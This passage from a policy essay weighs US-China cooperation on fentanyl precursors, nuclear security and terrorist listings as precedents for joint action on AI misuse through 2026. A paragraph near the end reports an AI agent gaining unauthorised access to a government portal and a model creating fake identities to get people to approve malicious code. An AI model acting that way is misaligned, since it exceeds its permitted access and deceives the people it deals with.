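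Gupta's word fits the evidence, since little of the cooperation was still working when it was suspended. American border officers had seized 2,130 pounds of fentanyl in July, before the break, and The Washington Times (2022) described seizures as already "skyrocketing". Experts interviewed by Zhuang in *Future US-China cooperation on tackling global drugs trade seen as unlikely* expected the suspension to have little effect on smuggling. The cooperation had largely failed before the Taiwan crisis, so the crisis is weaker evidence against its durability than it first appears. But the earlier failure also had political causes, including sanctions over Xinjiang and disappointment about tariffs.

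### The price of starting again

Liu Zhen reported in the South China Morning Post that drug regulators from the two countries met in June 2023. Police cooperation did not return until November, when Biden and Xi announced it at their San Francisco summit, along with renewed military talks and talks on AI. China mainly wanted a calmer relationship. It also wanted the US to lift its sanctions on the forensic institute, and the US did.

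The United States wanted China to act against drug precursors, and had spent the year making it embarrassing for China not to. It charged Chinese chemical companies, put China on its list of major drug-producing countries and started a coalition against synthetic drugs that nearly 100 countries joined without China. Xi's government then warned chemical companies about illegal sales, and a joint working group met in January 2024. China promised to control pill presses and help fight money laundering, both of which it had previously resisted.

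That September, China placed seven more substances under control. Three of them were fentanyl precursors that the UN had added to its control list in 2022, so a treaty already required part of what Beijing was offering the Americans. In November 2024, American prosecutors charged a company in Hubei, and China reported that it had made arrests and dissolved the firm. Liu considers this a sign that China can act against a particular company, but not proof of systematic enforcement.

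Trump made the exchange much more explicit. In February 2025 he put a 10% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl, and in March he doubled it. He wanted China to take stronger action against precursors, and China wanted the tariff removed. China retaliated with tariffs and published a white paper defending its record, but it did not suspend drug cooperation as it had in 2022. Suspending it would have helped Trump justify the tariff. In the summer of 2025, China scheduled two more precursors.

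In Busan, South Korea, on October 30, Trump and Xi agreed that China would further restrict precursor exports and the United States would cut its fentanyl tariff back to 10%. In November China began requiring permits to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada. It added three more in May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, and another two on September 22, the day before Xi's state visit to Washington began. ABC News' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) also reports that the US Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariff in February, so both of the 2026 additions came after the tariff had ended. Beijing still wanted other things from Trump, and the September summit produced a longer trade truce and mutual tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods.

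At that summit both governments welcomed recent arrests. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) mentions "dozens" of suspects in the two countries. In one case, the Americans sent information in May about two Chinese suspects, and Chinese police found that it matched a case they were already investigating. They combined the two and in August arrested 21 people in Hebei province and elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). The case concerned ingredients for synthetic cannabis, which two Americans had allegedly made and distributed to prisoners. Chinese police seized chemicals that China has not scheduled, so it can evidently act against at least some sellers of such chemicals.

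Another case shows how slow the work can be. In 2023 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) told China about a suspected chemical trafficker. In August 2026 a court in Wuhan sentenced a man to six years in prison and his son to five and a half. They had sold 123 batches for a total of 1.69 million yuan (about $250,000), according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).

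### Did Chinese controls save American lives?

Annual deaths appear to follow the state of cooperation closely. The figures below, which Liu takes from American health authorities, cover overdoses of all drugs:

| Year | Drug cooperation | US overdose deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Fading | 106,699 |
| 2022 | Suspended from August | 107,941 |
| 2023 | Suspended until November | 105,007 |
| 2024 | Resumed | 79,384 |
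| 2025 | Continued under the tariffs | About 70,000 (provisional) |

Monthly deaths began to fall in June 2023, according to *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* (2026), five months before Biden and Xi restored cooperation. The renewed cooperation can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. Felbab-Brown had warned against judging China by American deaths at all, because a cut in supply can take months or years to reach the street and cartels keep stocks.

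Chinese sellers may have cut back before their government acted. Domino Theory reports that cryptocurrency payments to Chinese precursor vendors began to fall sharply in June 2023, the month American prosecutors charged several Chinese chemical makers. If the charges scared sellers off, the United States achieved this by pressuring companies while Beijing was refusing to cooperate.

The best-known case for a Chinese role is *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026), in which Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues argue that fentanyl became scarce from the middle or end of 2023, possibly because of Chinese government actions. The purity of seized powder and the number of fatal overdoses both fell by about half between May 2023 and the end of 2024. In *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, an earlier analysis of one Reddit forum for fentanyl users, Vangelov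 and Reuter found the word "drought" in 18 of 13,682 threads before July 2023 and in 143 of 3,993 afterwards, 27 times as often. Deaths also fell in Canada, where criminals make their own fentanyl but also buy precursors from China. Even so, the researchers called inferences about Chinese policy "inherently speculative", according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*.

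*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) tested the purity argument region by region. Between July 2022 and September 2023, recorded purity doubled from 12.8% to 25.8%. Stronger fentanyl should kill more people, but the monthly death rate fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South, and rose only in the West, by 9%. Purity then dropped to 11.2% by September 2024, and deaths fell by 44% to 49% in every region. But deaths tracked consumer price inflation, which has no direct effect on overdoses, more closely than they had tracked purity in the original study. Two series can easily look connected just because they rise and fall around the same time.

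This casts more doubt on the purity figures than on the shortage itself. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA told its laboratories to concentrate on large wholesale samples, which tend to be purer, so purity on the street may have risen less than the figures suggest. Unreliable purity figures can neither prove nor rule out a shortage, but other evidence still points to weaker supply. The DEA reported signs that cartels were struggling to get some precursors. Its tally of seizures also stopped growing in 2024 for the first time since at least 2019, although this could mean either that there was less fentanyl or that less of it was found.

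Several other factors could explain the fall in deaths. More people carry naloxone, which reverses an overdose, and more can get treatment. Doctors prescribe fewer opioids, so fewer people become addicted. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* reports that prescriptions fell from 46.8 per 100 people in 2019 to 37.5 in 2023. Brookings (2025) suggests that cartels may have deliberately sold a less lethal product. Peter Reuter, who worked on the supply-shock study, told EMS1 that weaker demand should have lowered prices, but prices had not fallen. That is a fair argument against weaker demand as the main cause, but it does not apply to naloxone.

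Liu concludes that Chinese controls "may have contributed" to the decline in American drug deaths, and the evidence supports nothing stronger. That decline would be the most important result of the cooperation, but even after several years it is hard to show that the cooperation caused it.

### When only one side is suffering

China reports no fentanyl abuse problem. "This is a very important issue for the U.S.," Reuter told Domino Theory. "It's a very unimportant issue for China." Beijing can therefore suspend cooperation with almost no harm to its own public, while Washington has to worry that more Americans will die.

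China seems to regulate precursor exports more widely where the drugs come back to it. Exporters need permits to send 18 listed chemicals to North America and 41 to Myanmar, Laos or Afghanistan, according to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026). Producers in the Golden Triangle, which includes parts of Myanmar and Laos, supply heroin and methamphetamine to Chinese users. The numbers aren't a perfect comparison because different drugs need different ingredients. Exports of the listed chemicals to other countries need no such permit, so a North American buyer could order through a third country.

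China blames the fentanyl problem chiefly on American demand. In 2023 its embassy said that "the U.S. itself is the root cause of its drug problems". This is largely right about where the epidemic began, and Liu also blames American overprescribing, poor treatment and demand. But it doesn't excuse companies that knowingly supply cartels. The argument also strengthens Beijing's bargaining position, because if the problem is American, Chinese help is a favour that deserves something in return. According to VOA, a Chinese official said a "humanitarian spirit" guided the help.

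American officials accuse Beijing of using enforcement as leverage, and the record supports them. Felbab-Brown says that for a year and a half after August 2022 China "purposefully failed" to police the trade adequately. Washington also used linkage, imposing a tariff over fentanyl and then trading part of it away at Busan. This moved drugs up the agenda, but Liu warns that tariffs encourage visible regulatory steps without sustained local enforcement. China can easily announce a new list of chemicals before a summit, but it is much harder for Americans to see whether a provincial customs office is refusing licences. *What Washington Can Do to Address Fentanyl Flows from China* (Felbab-Brown, Caulkins and colleagues, 2025) also includes Felbab-Brown's warning that chemists can switch to common industrial and household chemicals that no government could reasonably restrict.

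The country that suffers less from a shared threat doesn't always demand something in return for cooperating. In the early 1980s, Chinese factories supplied most of the world's illegal methaqualone, the sedative sold as quaaludes. When private requests to China failed, DEA official Gene Haislip had his agency tell the press about the Chinese supply. China restricted exports in October 1982, and American deaths and injuries from the drug fell steeply. Public embarrassment worked better than it has with fentanyl, partly because China had to restrict one finished drug rather than a long list of chemicals with legitimate uses.

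AI misuse could lead to the same bargaining if it mainly harms one country. If extortion gangs used Chinese models to attack American hospitals but not Chinese ones, Beijing could ask for looser chip controls in exchange for tracing the gangs. It would have less leverage if the gangs attacked both countries, or if the threat were an engineered pathogen, which could spread to China.

### A shared interest or a shared summit

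A more hopeful reading is that the cooperation kept reviving because both countries do want to stop drug traffickers. China has severe drug laws and bitter memories of the Opium Wars, and after four years of negotiations Gupta was convinced that its officials understood addiction. The regulators met in June 2023, before the presidential deal. China also kept adding controls after the American court removed the fentanyl tariff, and the DEA's 2023 tip eventually led to convictions.

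But the timing suggests that concern about drugs did not drive the revivals. American deaths were near their peak throughout the suspension, yet China resumed cooperation only when it wanted better relations with Washington, and it timed its new export controls to presidential meetings. The shared interest gave the two governments something useful to do once they had decided to get along, but it did not make them get along, which an anchor would have to do.

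Some results of the cooperation outlasted its suspension. China did not repeal its 2019 ban, and sellers did not return to mailing finished fentanyl to the United States on the old scale. A ban written into Chinese law stays in force without the continued contact between governments that a joint investigation requires. But the ban still depended on Chinese police to enforce it, and the United States had no way to make them do so.

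## Nuclear terrorism and the dispute over who is a terrorist

Cooperation against nuclear terrorism is the strongest precedent for US-China work on AI misuse, partly because its results can last. Once bomb-grade uranium has been flown out of a country, nobody has to guard it there, whatever happens between Washington and Beijing. For years the two governments also agreed that terrorism in general was a common threat, but that agreement broke down over one small Uyghur group.

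### What Resolution 1540 requires

The older treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mainly bind governments. On April 28, 2004, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* to try to address non-state actors. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding rules when it sees a threat to peace. The resolution therefore applies even to countries that never joined the weapons treaties.

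The resolution gives states three main duties. They may not support in any way non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons. They must make such acts crimes under their own law. They must also track and guard dangerous materials and control their export and movement across borders. A state that secretly pays a proxy to acquire a chemical weapon would break the first duty, so the resolution deals with proxies more directly than the 2015 cyber commitments did.

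Governments report on their progress to a committee of the Council, and their first reports were due within six months. The committee can ask questions, but it can't inspect laboratories or punish anyone. A government could pass an excellent law and report it, but still leave dangerous materials unsecured.

The United States drafted the resolution, and the Council's five permanent members debated the text for months before opening it to the other ten members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. All five had nuclear weapons, and the resolution did not require them to give any up. Countries with weak laws and poorly guarded materials had to do the most to comply. The United States and China probably backed the resolution mainly because they could expect some protection from other countries' carelessness while changing little themselves.

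China's vote is weaker evidence that it felt the same threat. In the year of the resolution, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, began raising nuclear terrorism with Chinese nuclear scientists. They told him it was not a problem in China. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that it took several visits and workshops to change their minds. The Americans described the September 11 attacks and the nuclear material the Soviet Union had left at a test site in Kazakhstan.

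The 2008 Beijing Olympics made the danger easier to imagine, since China would be hosting an obvious target. American and Chinese agencies improved the protection of 11 facilities with radioactive materials near the Olympic venues and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. This is encouraging for supporters of AI cooperation, because the two countries started with different views of the threat and came to agree more closely by working together toward a deadline that mattered to China.

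### Two kilograms of uranium

China built nine miniature research reactors and sold five to Ghana, Nigeria, Syria, Pakistan and Iran, according to the Pulitzer Center's *The U.S.-China Nuclear Rapprochement* (2017). Scientists use them to analyse samples and train students. Each reactor contained about 1 kg of highly enriched uranium, in which 90% of the atoms were uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Terrorists would want this material because it works in the simplest type of nuclear bomb. It is also only weakly radioactive, so a thief could handle it fairly safely and border guards would have trouble detecting it.

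In 2009 the two countries agreed to replace the fuel. According to Pomper (2020), a researcher at the US-based James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the United States would pay $1.7 million and build a test facility in China, and China would pay to convert the reactors it had supplied.

The engineers lowered the enrichment without reducing the flow of neutrons that makes the reactor useful. The old core contained about 1.1 kg of uranium, of which 1 kg was uranium-235. The new one contains about 11 kg of uranium, but only around 13% of it is uranium-235. That gives nearly 1.4 kg of uranium-235, over a third more than before, in a form that nobody can use directly in a bomb.

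The partners first converted a prototype near Beijing. They finished converting Ghana's reactor on July 13, 2017, and sent about 1 kg of its old uranium back to China on August 28, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2017), which runs this work for the US government. Nigeria's reactor started up with its new core on November 2, 2018. In early December, a cargo plane took more than 1 kg of the reactor's old fuel to China, and Russian and Czech experts helped monitor the loading (NNSA, 2018).

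The Nigerian operation is good evidence that the cooperation was durable. It went ahead even though Trump had begun his tariffs on China that year and the ministerial talks on cybercrime had lapsed. Defense News' *How the US and China collaborated to get nuclear material* (2019) describes the removal team waiting in Ghana for negotiators to finish, on an evening when Trump had threatened China with a larger American nuclear arsenal.

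All nine Chinese reactors together held about 9 kg of uranium, compared with about 64 kg in the Hiroshima bomb, so a terrorist group would have needed much more from somewhere else. Removing the uranium was cheap and still worth doing, because some of these reactors stand on lightly guarded university campuses and the jihadist group Boko Haram was active in Nigeria, which had one of them.

### The Beijing centre and what remains

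The other large project was a training centre in Fangshan, on the edge of Beijing. Obama and Hu Jintao, then China's president, agreed in January 2011 to build it, and it opened on March 18, 2016. Both governments paid for it, and it can train about 2,000 people a year from China and the rest of the Asia-Pacific, according to Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016). Trainees learn to test security equipment, detect intruders and intercept smugglers.

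Two weeks later, in the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Statement on Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2016), the presidents also promised to hold annual talks on nuclear security and work together to catch nuclear smugglers. China would convert its remaining reactors of this type at Shenzhen University, and those abroad if their owners asked. Officials held a first meeting on smuggling in Beijing that October.

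The Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* praises the two countries' progress on nuclear security in "every area except the one that arguably matters most: the military sector". American and Chinese weapons laboratories had started working together in the 1990s, but China broke off contact after a US House committee's 1999 Cox Report accused it of stealing American warhead designs.

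The general in charge of China's nuclear weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial" before he would resume it. The American official responsible told Hecker that the Bush administration could agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". A dispute about who had benefited from old cooperation therefore prevented new cooperation that both sides said they wanted, which is a clear example of the relative-gains problem. The Americans ended up working mainly with China's civilian institutes, and Hecker isn't sure how much of the improved security reached the military sites.

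Success in keeping uranium from terrorists did not lead to restraint between the states either. Hecker believes that cooperation helped China become a responsible nuclear power, but he also describes China as moving towards an arsenal close to those of Russia and the United States. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes a similar outcome with export controls. China set up its controls in the 1990s, under American pressure and with American technical help, to stop dangerous technology from spreading. It now uses them to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need.

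Official cooperation has since stopped. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit, says strategic competition has "derailed official engagement on nuclear security". A Track II dialogue between experts continues, and it met at the Beijing centre in July 2026. The experts discussed AI-driven cyberattacks on nuclear facilities, among other things, and agreed that people must stay involved whenever such facilities use AI to make decisions. The centre still trains guards and inspectors, but Thorpe (2026), a fellow at NTI, thinks it would be "exceedingly difficult" for the two governments to build one like it today.

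The reactor work also slowed. In June 2020 the reactors in Iran, Pakistan and Syria, and one in Shenzhen, still used the old fuel. Syria now plans to convert its reactor. Its atomic energy chief told Qatar's state news agency in *Head of AECS to QNA* that Syrian experts had discussed the details in Vienna with teams from Canada, the United States and several other countries. He did not mention China, which supplied the reactor. Venezuela gave up the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2026, the first country to do so since Nigeria, and 24 countries still have weapons-usable material, according to NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026).

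### The East Turkestan Islamic Movement

After September 11, 2001, China wanted the United States to treat militants from Xinjiang as terrorists. Uyghurs who want independence for Xinjiang, their home region, call it East Turkestan. The US government resisted at first. In December 2001, the State Department's senior counterterrorism official, Francis Taylor, said in Beijing that the United States did not regard supporters of an independent East Turkestan as part of the global terrorist network.

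Washington made an exception eight months later, on August 26, 2002, when Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage announced in Beijing that the United States had listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) as a terrorist group. The listing followed "months of pressure from Beijing", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM)*. The Southeast Missourian's *Muslim group in China added to US list of foreign terrorists* reported that, the day before the announcement, China had published rules on missile exports that Washington had long demanded, and that President Jiang Zemin was due to visit the United States in October. The timing suggests that the listing was part of a bargain, but it isn't proof.

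The American embassy in Beijing gave a different reason, saying that ETIM had planned attacks on American interests abroad. In September the UN added the group to its list of al-Qaeda's associates, at the request of the United States, China, Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan. The U.S. Treasury's *Press Statement on the UN Designation of The Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement* cited Kyrgyz claims that two suspected members had planned to attack embassies in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan's capital. It also blamed ETIM for more than 200 attacks and at least 162 deaths between 1990 and 2001. A Chinese government paper had given the same totals that January, but for several East Turkestan groups together. American officials seem to have taken China's figures and attributed them all to ETIM.

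Washington tried to limit its concession. It froze ETIM's assets but kept the group off its main list of foreign terrorist organisations, and officials told VOA that the decision did not endorse a general crackdown on Uyghurs. Uyghur organisations and human rights advocates told RFE/RL (2002) that the decision would still give China more freedom to act in Xinjiang. The United States later added ETIM to its Terrorist Exclusion List, which it uses to keep foreigners with terrorist links out of the country.

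Secretary of State Mike Pompeo removed ETIM from the exclusion list in an order dated October 20, 2020, which became public on November 5. The U.S. State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* explains that the United States had seen "no credible evidence for more than a decade" that ETIM still existed. The United States still kept ETIM on its financial sanctions list, which freezes the group's assets, because the UN listing required it to.

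Beijing reacted angrily. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on November 6, 2020* (2020), Wang pointed out that the United States had co-sponsored the UN listing. He accused it of a "double standard" and of condoning terrorist groups when that suited Washington.

Wang had a point about the inconsistency. The American explanation depends on treating the Turkistan Islamic Party, a violent group active in Syria and Afghanistan, as a separate organisation that Beijing wrongly calls ETIM. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation* (2010), written for American lawmakers, had described the two as the same group. A decade without evidence also doesn't explain why Washington acted in 2020 rather than 2015.

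Xinjiang probably explains why the United States dropped the terrorist listing. The State Department said China had detained more than one million Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities since 2017 and used counterterrorism as a pretext for genocide. Chinese officials replied that their policies had prevented any terrorist violence in the country since 2016. An American government that held this view of Xinjiang would have been reluctant to keep a listing that China could cite in its defence. The State Department also accused China of labelling Uyghur asylum seekers as terrorists to get other countries to send them back.

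The two countries still had terrorist enemies in common. On November 2, 2020, four days before Wang spoke, a gunman killed four people in Vienna, including a Chinese citizen, and Islamic State claimed the attack. Both governments considered Islamic State a terrorist organisation, but that agreement did not settle their dispute over the Uyghurs.

### From uranium to AI models

In the Brookings essays, Zheng Lefeng attributes the success of nuclear controls to strict control of materials and technology, rules that made each state responsible for the companies and people within its borders, and agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng thinks these methods "cannot be directly transplanted" to AI. Zheng also writes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly targeted states, and that limits on terrorists developed from it indirectly, over decades. This history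 is a problem for the anchor argument, which requires protection from terrorists to come first and rules about states to follow.

The scarcity of highly enriched uranium greatly helped cooperation against nuclear terrorism. The world has about 1,240 tonnes of it, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, and Russia and the United States own 1,161 tonnes (94%). A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that anyone who has it can share with a thousand people in an afternoon for almost nothing. Training a leading model requires many advanced chips, which are scarce, but a person who downloads or steals the finished model doesn't need to train it. The dispute over American export controls would also complicate a joint effort to control those chips.

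Uranium can also be counted. Inspectors watched the fuel go into a cask in Nigeria, and once it had left, Nigeria had none. Someone can copy an AI model without removing the original, so a company that deletes a dangerous model can't prove that no copies exist. Biological weapons, which Resolution 1540 also covers, already present the same problem. O'Hanlon notes in his Brookings essay that governments have not managed to create a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention.

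AI most resembles the nuclear case in having few suppliers. One Chinese state company had supplied the African reactors, so China knew exactly what was in them, could make the new fuel and could take back the old. Rules for American and Chinese laboratories would likewise cover most of the top AI models before release. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can keep blocking dangerous requests, but once it publishes an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it can supply it to others, and the company cannot recall the copies.

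Zheng's second method, making states responsible for what happens within their borders, depends less on scarcity. The Security Council could in principle order every country to criminalize certain kinds of AI misuse and supervise its AI developers, as it did for weapons with Resolution 1540 in 2004. Zheng wants the UN to clarify such responsibilities. But Resolution 1540 placed little burden on the five permanent members when they accepted it, whereas rules for AI developers would affect some of the most valuable companies in the United States and China.

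The scientists in Ghana and Nigeria also never had to agree on who might steal the uranium, because removing it put it out of reach of Boko Haram, a corrupt guard and everyone else. The ETIM listing required both governments to agree that a particular group was terrorist, and that agreement did not last. Chan's proposals for AI include measures of both kinds. Guardrails that stop a model from helping anyone design a pathogen are like the new reactor fuel in that they don't require agreement on who the terrorists are, though they work only until somebody removes them. Exchanging information about suspicious users is much more like the ETIM listing, because the governments would have to agree on who counts as suspicious, and China might well include a Uyghur activist.

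## AI misuse in US-China talks, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese presidents have met six times since November 2023, and AI came up at every meeting. Misuse by non-state actors became the stated reason for talking about AI only in May 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. By early December, neither government appeared to have published the protocol.

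### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023, at the summit that also restored counternarcotics cooperation. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve their safety. The Chinese account only listed talks on AI among the kinds of dialogue the presidents wanted to strengthen. Neither account of the AI talks mentioned criminals or terrorists.

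American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a White House technology official and a State Department envoy led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's North America and Oceania department led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* names four supporting Chinese agencies, for science, economic planning, the internet and industry. The Ministry of Public Security, which works with the FBI on fraud and drugs, is not among them. In Geopolitechs' view, China treated the talks as one pillar of the relationship, much like past climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

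The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to take the lead in governing the technology. So misuse was on the agenda from the first round, but the Americans counted the Chinese government among the suspected offenders.

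That August, Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that the Chinese press release indicated another round of AI talks. That round did not take place while Biden was president. Xiao calls it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

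At Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published this in nearly the same words. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently. Before the 2026 talks, Asia Society called the nuclear statement the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

The two governments' first substantive agreement on AI concerned nuclear weapons, their most sensitive weapons, which is some evidence against the proposal to start with criminals. But the Lima statement required little of either government. Neither is known to have wanted a machine to decide when to launch its missiles, and neither got any way of checking on the other. Even so, Sullivan needed more than a year to negotiate it.

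The Geneva channel met once and did not survive the change of administration in Washington, mainly because of how the United States had staffed it, according to Asia Society. The State Department envoy's post disappeared too. The channel was even less durable than the cybercrime dialogue, which held a fourth meeting under a new president.

### Bessent's protocol

Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Xi listed AI as one subject on which the two countries could work together, and telecom fraud, money laundering, illegal immigration and infectious diseases as separate ones. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), covers fentanyl, soybeans and rare earths but does not mention AI.

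Preventing misuse by non-state actors became an aim of the talks when Trump visited Beijing the following May. David Lawder of Reuters reported on May 14 that the delegations were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed major flaws in software, which made it easy to imagine a criminal using a similar model to exploit such flaws.

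In a CNBC interview, Bessent presented the plan largely as an extension of American leadership. He said Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* quotes him saying Washington would use "US best practices, US values" and "then roll those out to the world." At home, a Chinese official would have had trouble defending a protocol described in those terms.

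Neither government's account of the visit mentioned the protocol. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), records the sale of 200 Boeing aircraft and the reopening of the Chinese market to American beef, but nothing about AI. Two days after its publication, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention non-state actors, which the Americans had announced as the focus of the talks.

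Open-weight models may explain some of this. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Taken literally, Bessent's aim would have required Chinese companies to stop letting anyone download their best models, a practice that helps them win foreign users. The leading American companies would have given up much less, since they mostly sell access to models that stay on their own servers. Chinese negotiators would have had good reason to see the protocol this way, though it is only a guess that they did.

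Opinion in Washington was divided from the start, but not along party lines. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, told Semafor that he was open to an AI channel but would need to see the details. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Trump and Xi had created a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods" at the summit, which seemed to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room".

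The talks also started late. Bessent had said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. In July, Quartz reported that the governments were aiming for September and had not yet settled the attendees, place or agenda. China wanted technical rather than political talks, a change from 2024, when it had sent a delegation led by diplomats. The change was probably helpful, because engineers can compare ways of testing a model without first settling what each country thinks of the other.

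### The September dialogue and the incident channel

Officials first made informal contact at meetings of the G20, which the United States is chairing this year. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Both countries also signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, a statement that Domino Theory took as a sign of some common ground.

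The two governments then held formal AI talks just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" and places them within consultations on economic and trade issues. In Geneva, by contrast, security officials and diplomats had led the talks. Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, has regular access to senior Chinese counterparts. He is also negotiating tariffs with them, so either side can very easily make progress on AI safety conditional on trade.

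On the morning of September 24, the main day of the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He said China wanted the same. But Xi used the meeting to urge safeguards that would keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Earlier that month, Trump had called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, and Chinese state media had called similar warnings fearmongering meant to help America.

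Two days later, the governments published their results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
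| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", a term researchers usually use for a system far more capable than people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text, however, kept "AI". The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason to check American reports of what Xi has agreed to against the Chinese version.

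Neither passage mentions criminals, terrorists or misuse. Xi came closest when he told Trump during the visit that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". His phrase would cover a terrorist designing a pathogen, but also a foreign government using AI to spy on China. The phrase was not included in the agreed items.

The change of subject from criminals to incidents followed several months of alarming news about AI systems acting without human oversight. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August, it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. A researcher's public resignation from Anthropic then put the fear of losing control of AI in the headlines. These events, none of which required a criminal's involvement, gave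 the two governments a reason to discuss their own companies' systems. The proposal to start with non-state actors had been designed to postpone that discussion.

### What nobody has specified about the channel

The published terms of the incident channel fit in one sentence, and neither government has named the office that will staff it. In a November speech, Bessent called it a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, adding the words "direct" and "serious" without defining them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the whole Chinese statement on the summit as one page long and "light on details".

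The lack of a definition of "incident" would soon cause problems. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network by mistake. This looks like an AI incident, but nothing in the text obliges Washington to report it, and the company might ask officials not to. If a gang in Guangdong used a Chinese model to attack an American water company, an American official could treat the attack as an AI incident or refer it to the FBI's working group on cyber fraud. Chinese officials could reply that it was a police matter, or that it had nothing to do with AI because the gang could have written the malware without the model.

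The September texts also do not require the side that receives an alert to answer, investigate, shut anything down or keep the information confidential. The 2015 cyber commitments were vague too, but they promised "timely responses". On November 10, Bessent was still describing the AI channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. The cybercrime hotline that Obama and Xi promised took about 15 months to open, and at that pace the AI channel would open in December 2027.

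Supporters can reasonably answer that officials often announce a channel first and work out its rules later. They can also make a good case for a channel based on the risk of misunderstanding. According to a document from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, the major powers trust each other so little that one could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. Criminal attacks could be misread in this way as easily as accidents. If a gang used AI to attack one country's power grid and the other country's government appeared responsible, a quick denial from that government might be very valuable, provided that the attacked country believed it.

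Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. This is sensible advice, but the precedent is less reassuring because China cancelled the maritime talks, along with others, in August 2022 over Taiwan. China resumed them in 2024, so they did last, but they were suspended during the kind of crisis for which people want a channel.

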